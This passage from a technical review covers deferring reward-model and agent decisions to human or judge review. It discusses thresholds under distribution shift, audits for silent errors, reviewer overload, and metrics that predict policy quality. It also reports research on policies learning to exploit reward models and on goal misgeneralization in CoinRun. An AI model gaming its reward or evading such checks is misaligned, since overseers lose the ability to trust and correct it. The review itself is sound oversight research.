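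SHIFT-JEV assigns each input to the most similar known group and uses a separate threshold, meant to be stricter, for unfamiliar inputs. This made little difference because that threshold was often no stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every input gave the fewest failures, three and two out of 27, but lowered the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

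They also monitored the stream of decisions for changes. One test compared how often the model chose each option in the latest 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. It detected 95–99% of changes in how common each answer was, while tests based on confidence or on the model's embeddings missed them. A reward model's options are "first" and "second", and randomizing the order keeps both near 50% whatever the policy does. The operator would therefore have to monitor something else about the winning responses, such as their length or whether they cite sources.

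An alarm can trigger recalibration with new labels, which restores the guarantee for the new source. After continually training their models, Saeed and colleagues recalibrated with 160 labelled cases per group. On the original tasks, the larger model then had an error rate of 4.7% at 86% coverage, and the smaller one had a rate of 11.6%, slightly above the target, at 65% coverage. Each figure comes from a single run.

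The operator has to repeat recalibration as the policy trains. If every threshold were unsafe and the tests were independent, certifying 20 checkpoints at 95% confidence each would give a 64% chance of at least one false approval. Keeping that chance below 5% raises the minimum from 59 to 117 error-free comparisons per checkpoint. Each result covers only the policy that wrote the responses, so the operator also has to decide how much training to allow before the next check.

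### Silent errors and overloaded reviewers

After a shift, a threshold can fail in two ways that need different checks. The system may accept many more wrong verdicts while the deferral rate stays normal, or it may correctly treat the new cases as uncertain and defer more of them than the reviewers can handle.

In SHIFT-JEV's tests on bank requests and financial news topics, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time. No threshold on the confidence score could have made those decisions safe, and the operator could not have detected the problem from the confidence values alone.

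Labeling a random sample of accepted comparisons at regular intervals can reveal silent errors. Suppose the error limit is 5% and each audit covers 100 comparisons. An alarm set to go off at ten or more errors will do so 3% of the time if the true error rate is 5%, 55% of the time if it is 10%, and 94% of the time if it is 15%. Larger audits detect smaller increases. If the usual reviewer tends to repeat the reward model's mistakes, someone else has to label the sample.

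An audit can fail to set off the alarm even if the true error rate is above 5%. For example, four errors in 100 wouldn't set it off, but they are compatible with a true error rate of about 9%. An operator who needs to show again that the rate is below 5% has to use the stricter counts from the start of this section.

Overload is easier to notice because detecting it requires no labels. With a 5% error target, the full SHIFT-JEV system abstained on every shifted input with the smaller model and answered only 1.4% with the larger one. It stayed within the error limit only because it decided almost nothing. In five of the six runs, it also abstained on every familiar input, so the strict target and small calibration sets were enough to cause this without any shift. Even the mild shift in *Trust or Escalate* raised the share of abstentions from 52% to 68%, which would mean 31% more reviews.

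Suppose a system handles 1,000 comparisons an hour and normally defers 200, while its reviewers can decide 250. If a distribution shift raises deferrals to 450 an hour, the backlog grows by 200 an hour. After eight hours, 1,600 comparisons are waiting, and the reviewers would need more than six hours to clear them even if no new ones arrived.

Whether overload only slows the system or also makes it unsafe depends on how the system handles the backlog. Suppose it accepts the reward model's rankings for the 200 comparisons an hour that reviewers can't reach. If 30% of those are wrong, they add 60 errors an hour to the roughly 28 from the 550 comparisons accepted normally, which have a 5% error rate. The error rate among all unreviewed rankings is then about 12%, even though the threshold is working as intended. During policy training, it is safer to leave out the 200 comparisons or pause the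 run. An agent that can't wait for review may have to refuse the action.

The operator can check for overload by running the threshold on each shifted test set and on responses from several checkpoints of an optimised policy, then comparing the highest deferral rate with the reviewers' capacity. The operator should measure capacity in hours, because uncertain cases can take longer to review. Once the threshold is in use, the operator should track both the deferral rate and the age of the oldest waiting case. A falling deferral rate should also prompt an audit, because it could mean that the policy has learned to write responses on which the reward model is confidently wrong.

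## Testing which measurements predict the outcome of deferral

An operator can use a test set to estimate how often a reward model's undeferred verdicts will be wrong, but the final goal is good behavior from the trained policy or agent. AUGRC, ECE and similar measurements help in choosing a deferral system only if systems that score better on them also lead to better behavior. Researchers have tested this link for reward-model accuracy, with mixed results, but have hardly tested it for uncertainty.

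### Outcomes to measure

The outcomes that matter are the true quality of the trained policy, the number of harmful actions an agent takes without asking, and the number of reviews used. An evaluator has to report all three, because an agent could avoid all unreviewed harmful actions by always asking, or avoid all reviews by never asking.

The average gold reward J measures quality, but its scale differs between gold models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, rescale it as

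(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where π is the policy trained with the reward model under test, π₀ is the starting policy, and π* is a policy trained in the same way on the gold reward itself. If π has a gold reward of 1.6, π₀ has 1.0 and π* has 2.0, the result is 0.6, so training achieved 60% of the gain that the gold reward would have produced. A negative result means that training made the policy worse.

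The evaluator should count the tasks in which the agent took at least one harmful action without asking. Counting individual actions would score an agent that took ten harmful actions in one task the same as an agent that took one in each of ten tasks, even though the second agent ruined ten tasks. The evaluator should also measure the reviewers' time over the whole run, because the deferral rate can change as the policy trains.

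*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) combines reward and reviews into one total by subtracting a penalty for each step that an expert takes on the agent's behalf. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step. At α = 0 there is no penalty, and at α = 1 an agent that hands over the whole task has a total of about zero. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so that each expert step subtracts 0.1α. An agent that earns 8 points with 20 expert steps has a total of 8 at α = 0 and 6 at α = 1, an average of 7. An agent that always asks falls from 10 to 0, an average of 5. The paper compares agents by this average, which is the area under the curve of total against α, so it doesn't have to choose a single α. The total includes harm only as lost reward, so irreversible harm still needs to be counted separately.

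To test an offline measurement, the evaluator computes it for many combinations of reward model and uncertainty score, runs deferral with each, and checks whether the two orders agree. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's rank on the measurement and its rank on the outcome. It is 1 if the orders are identical and averages zero if they are unrelated.

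### What accuracy predicts

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test for accuracy, without deferral. They fine-tuned ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

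Wen and colleagues call the link between reward-model accuracy and policy quality weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75. Still, policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could differ a lot in quality. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as optimisation continued, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model, including some about as accurate as those used with the first.

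The choice of test comparisons also mattered. Accuracy on pairs of a middling response and a poor one best predicted the outcome for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a very good response and a middling one best predicted it for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards good responses. An uncertainty score meant for reinforcement learning should therefore be tested on comparisons where both responses are fairly good, which public benchmarks often lack.

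Malik and colleagues tested how well their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts results when reward models are used to select responses and when they are used in PPO training. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 responses. They could run PPO with only 17 reward models, and every run started from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

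| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model, or different training prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark improved the policy by 6.1 points, while the one that scored 72.6 improved it by only 0.4. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient.

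The published scores also show how much a correlation depends on which models a study includes. For the nine models in the first row, the rank correlation between benchmark score and final policy is −0.33. Adding the three poor models raises it to 0.44, and adding the last five lowers it to −0.04. None of these correlations differs clearly from zero. A study of uncertainty scores could likewise produce a high correlation by including a few scores that are too poor for anyone to use.

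Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. This is reasonable for comparing what reward models can achieve, but it hides overoptimization, because a run that peaked early and then collapsed is scored at its peak. A test of deferral should use a stopping point fixed in advance.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the reward across the current policy's responses to a prompt. If all the likely responses get almost the same reward, training does little to favour one over another.

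Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two responses. Rewards of 1 and −1 have a variance of 1, while rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 have a variance of 0.01. Both pairs rank the responses in the same order, so their accuracy is the same, but the lower limit on training time is 4.6 times as high for the second pair. Multiplying the second pair's rewards by ten would remove this difference, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The remaining differences in variance come from how far apart each reward model scores the responses this particular policy tends to write.

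To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models. Five had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The sixth ranked every pair of responses in the same order as the gold model but gave them rewards that were close together.

| Property of the reward model | Rank correlation with the rise in gold reward |
|---|---|
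| Reward variance | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies combined | 0.83 |

With six models, a correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The artificial sixth model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, also lowers the correlations for accuracy. The figures are for the first epoch of training, and a reward model that improves the policy quickly may also soon start to make it worse. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own reward the most, but because the model was inaccurate, the gold reward rose less than with others. The theory is a good reason to record reward variance as well as accuracy, but not instead of it.

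In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The rescaled measure of quality can therefore exceed 1 in short runs, but this doesn't mean that the reward model is more accurate than the gold model.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses, while Razin and colleagues found that reward models with low accuracy on those responses trained policies poorly. The difference may come from how they made their reward models. Reversing labels makes a reward model worse on all kinds of response, so any reasonable test set will reveal the damage. Training on other models' responses makes it worse mainly on the policy's own responses. Uncertainty scores are more likely to have this second kind of weakness, because they depend on what the training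 data covered.

Deferral can itself change the variance of the rewards. In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, for example, a judge's verdict could enlarge a small predicted difference. A policy trained with deferral could therefore improve because the rewards are further apart, even if the judge corrects nothing. A control run would test this by selecting the same comparisons for deferral but keeping the reward model's own verdicts, enlarged to the size of the judge's. If that policy improved as much as the one trained with real reviews, the judge's corrections would not explain the improvement.

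### What is known about measurements of uncertainty

The closest evidence on uncertainty comes from Wen and colleagues, whose measurements included expected calibration error (ECE). With five responses per prompt, the rank correlation between ECE and policy quality was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same responses.

This result is evidence against using ECE to choose reward models for training, but we can learn little from it about deferral, because none of these runs deferred anything. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so wrong probabilities do no harm there, but they can do harm when the deferral threshold is calculated from costs.

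None of the studies discussed so far correlates AURC, AUGRC or the performance of an overoptimization alarm with the outcome of deferral across many systems. *RewardUQ* stopped before policy training, and Xu and colleagues trained only three pairs of policies to compare deferral by uncertainty with random deferral. Other researchers may have done such a study, but on the evidence here, the choice between these measurements rests on arguments about what each one counts.

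### Agents that act over many steps

A reward model scores each comparison separately, so a missed deferral results in one error. Because an agent's steps depend on each other, one wrong step can make the rest of the task pointless, and asking for help changes which situations the agent faces later.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere in the test levels. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in the test. The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, to choose its next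 action.

The uncertainty scores came from the agent's own action probabilities, not from a reward model. They included the entropy of those probabilities and the probability of the most likely action. Trinh and colleagues ran 1,000 levels per setting and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked. Asking based on any of the five scores did better than never asking, and the scores did not differ significantly from one another.

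But asking at random did significantly better than all five. The agent rarely asked for help near the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already run past the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough to help.

A step-by-step measurement can miss this problem completely. Suppose a level lasts 100 steps and the character can't turn back. The agent acts wrongly on five steps near the coin, where its uncertainty is lowest, and on 20 steps at the wall, where its uncertainty is highest. The AUROC for wrong steps is then 0.80, and asking the expert on the most uncertain 20% of steps catches 80% of the wrong steps, but the agent never gets the coin. If one expert action near the coin is enough, asking at random on 20% of steps gets the coin in 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of levels.

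Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector for unusual observations. It was barely better than the action-based scores when applied to the screen image, and roughly matched random asking when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. To find out whether much better timing was possible, they trained two asking rules directly on the test levels, which a real operator couldn't do. Both rules did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

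The rule that took the screen as input deferred on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule that took only the agent's internal representation as input deferred less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to defer near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation contains no information about the coin. If they are right, no score calculated from that representation could have triggered deferral at the right moment for the right reason. A reward model has the same problem when its embedding doesn't capture the flaw in a response, as in the earlier example of the two proofs.

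Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. They trained and tested more than 2,600 rules for when to ask. No method was consistently best, and the methods performed substantially worse than the best rules the researchers could find with access to the test conditions.

Danesh and colleagues also propose predicting the outcome by simulating the deferral, because the evaluator has neither the real expert nor the unfamiliar tasks before deployment. The agent is already good at its training tasks, so it can stand in for the expert there. A weaker agent, trained on only a few of those tasks, stands in for the agent that needs help. The evaluator tries every candidate rule for when to ask for help on this pair and keeps the one with the best result. Danesh and colleagues report that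 this way of choosing worked well, and that the simple kinds of rule they tried were the main limit on performance. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do on the unfamiliar tasks, because the weaker agent should do about as badly.

An evaluator could adapt this to reward models by training a weak one on a narrow subset of the comparisons and using the full reward model as its reviewer. Unlike AUGRC, the results would reflect the reviewer's mistakes and the effect of deferral on training. The weak model's errors might not resemble the exploits that a policy finds in the full model, so evaluators would still need a test on optimised responses.

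### When one mistake is irreversible

Averages are misleading when a single mistake can be catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging them. An agent that is safe with probability 99.9% at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, compared with 90% for an agent that is safe with probability 99.99%. An ordinary test of a few hundred steps couldn't distinguish these two agents.

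Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also prove that an agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur. Over a long enough time, the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's can then be made as small as desired, while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero.

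A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act alone when its situation is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and ask for help otherwise. The total chance of catastrophe has to shrink, which is stricter than requiring the average chance per step to shrink. If the chance at each of T steps is 1/T, the average goes to zero as T grows, but the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at about 63%.

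These theorems concern idealised agents and assume a useful measure of which situations are similar. The CoinRun agent's internal representation apparently didn't provide one. The follow-up also notes that nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. A single deployment without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that an agent asks for help when it should, and an evaluator needs many simulated runs.

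Live systems also need different methods of analysis. Palomba and colleagues show how to estimate the benefit of deferral even when the model gives no verdict on deferred cases. Their method compares cases just above and just below the deferral threshold, which should be nearly alike except for who decided them. If decisions are correct in 88% of the just-deferred cases and 80% of the just-kept ones, deferral improves accuracy by about eight percentage points near the threshold. The benefit could be larger or smaller for cases further away.

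This assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the result of another. The assumption is plausible for separate comparisons but false for an agent's steps, because the expert's action at step 10 changes what the agent faces at step 11. For agents, the evaluator should randomly assign whole tasks to different rules for when to ask the expert, then compare the finished tasks.

### A study that could settle it

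A decisive study would measure each deferral system offline first and only then train policies with it. One design is:

1. Train several dozen reward models that a developer might realistically use, varying the starting model, the data and the training method.
2. Give each an uncertainty score drawn at random from a large set of candidates, and record its accuracy, ECE, AURC, AUGRC, AUROC, reward variance and gain over random deferral, on both ordinary and optimised responses.
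3. Train one policy with deferral by that score and another with random deferral, using the same reward model, reviewer, review budget and number of training steps.
4. Measure the gold reward of both final policies with a gold model that is unrelated to the reward model and the reviewer, and check a sample with human labels.
5. Correlate each offline measurement with the difference between the two policies.

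Taking the difference in the last step removes most of the effect of the reward model's quality, so a measurement can't succeed merely by tracking reward-model accuracy. A few of the reward models should also have a run with no deferral, the control with enlarged verdicts, and a run in which the review budget goes to comparisons that the gold model marks as errors. The last run shows how much a perfect ranking could have gained. If it hardly beats random deferral, the experiment can't distinguish good uncertainty scores from bad ones.

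The number of systems matters most. With ten systems, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of ten systems would detect it only about 28% of the time, and a study would need about 31 systems to detect it 80% of the time.

Published studies often compare fewer models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked six reward models on a benchmark of individual users' preferences and compared the ranking with the quality of the resulting policies. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, which Ma and colleagues describe as strong. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 33% and 25% of the time, respectively. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on about 1,000 comparisons, which makes each accuracy precise,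 but the correlations are still computed from only six models.

Random variation between training runs weakens the measured correlation further. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and repeating a run with a new seed changes its result about as much as changing the uncertainty score does. With one run of each kind per reward model, the measured correlation would average about 0.35, and detecting it with 80% probability would require about 67 reward models and 134 runs. Averaging three runs of each kind would raise the correlation to about 0.46 and reduce the number of reward models needed to about 36, but increase the number of runs to 216. Adding reward models is therefore a better use of computing time than adding seeds, apart from a few repeats to estimate the noise.

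The researchers should test a different selection of uncertainty scores on each reward model. If they test the same six on every model and the scores come out in the same order each time, 20 reward models provide little more evidence than one about whether a measurement can rank scores. As with thresholds, testing many measurements makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the researchers should name one main measurement before they see the results.

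The study could start with far more systems if it used best-of-n selection, but the results of Malik and colleagues show that findings from best-of-n might not carry over to reinforcement learning. Harmful actions would have to be studied in a separate experiment with agents. That experiment would need about 2,300 tasks per asking rule to have 80% power to distinguish a rule that lets through harm in 2% of tasks from one that lets it through in 1%. Simulated environments where harm is more common would reduce the number of tasks needed, but a rule that works there might not work where harm is rare.

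The gain over random deferral on optimised responses is the most promising candidate for the main measurement because it includes the reviewer's mistakes and uses responses like those the policy will write. It is also one of the most expensive to collect. If AUGRC on ordinary held-out comparisons predicted the outcome equally well, developers could choose an uncertainty score without optimising a policy or paying for reviews.
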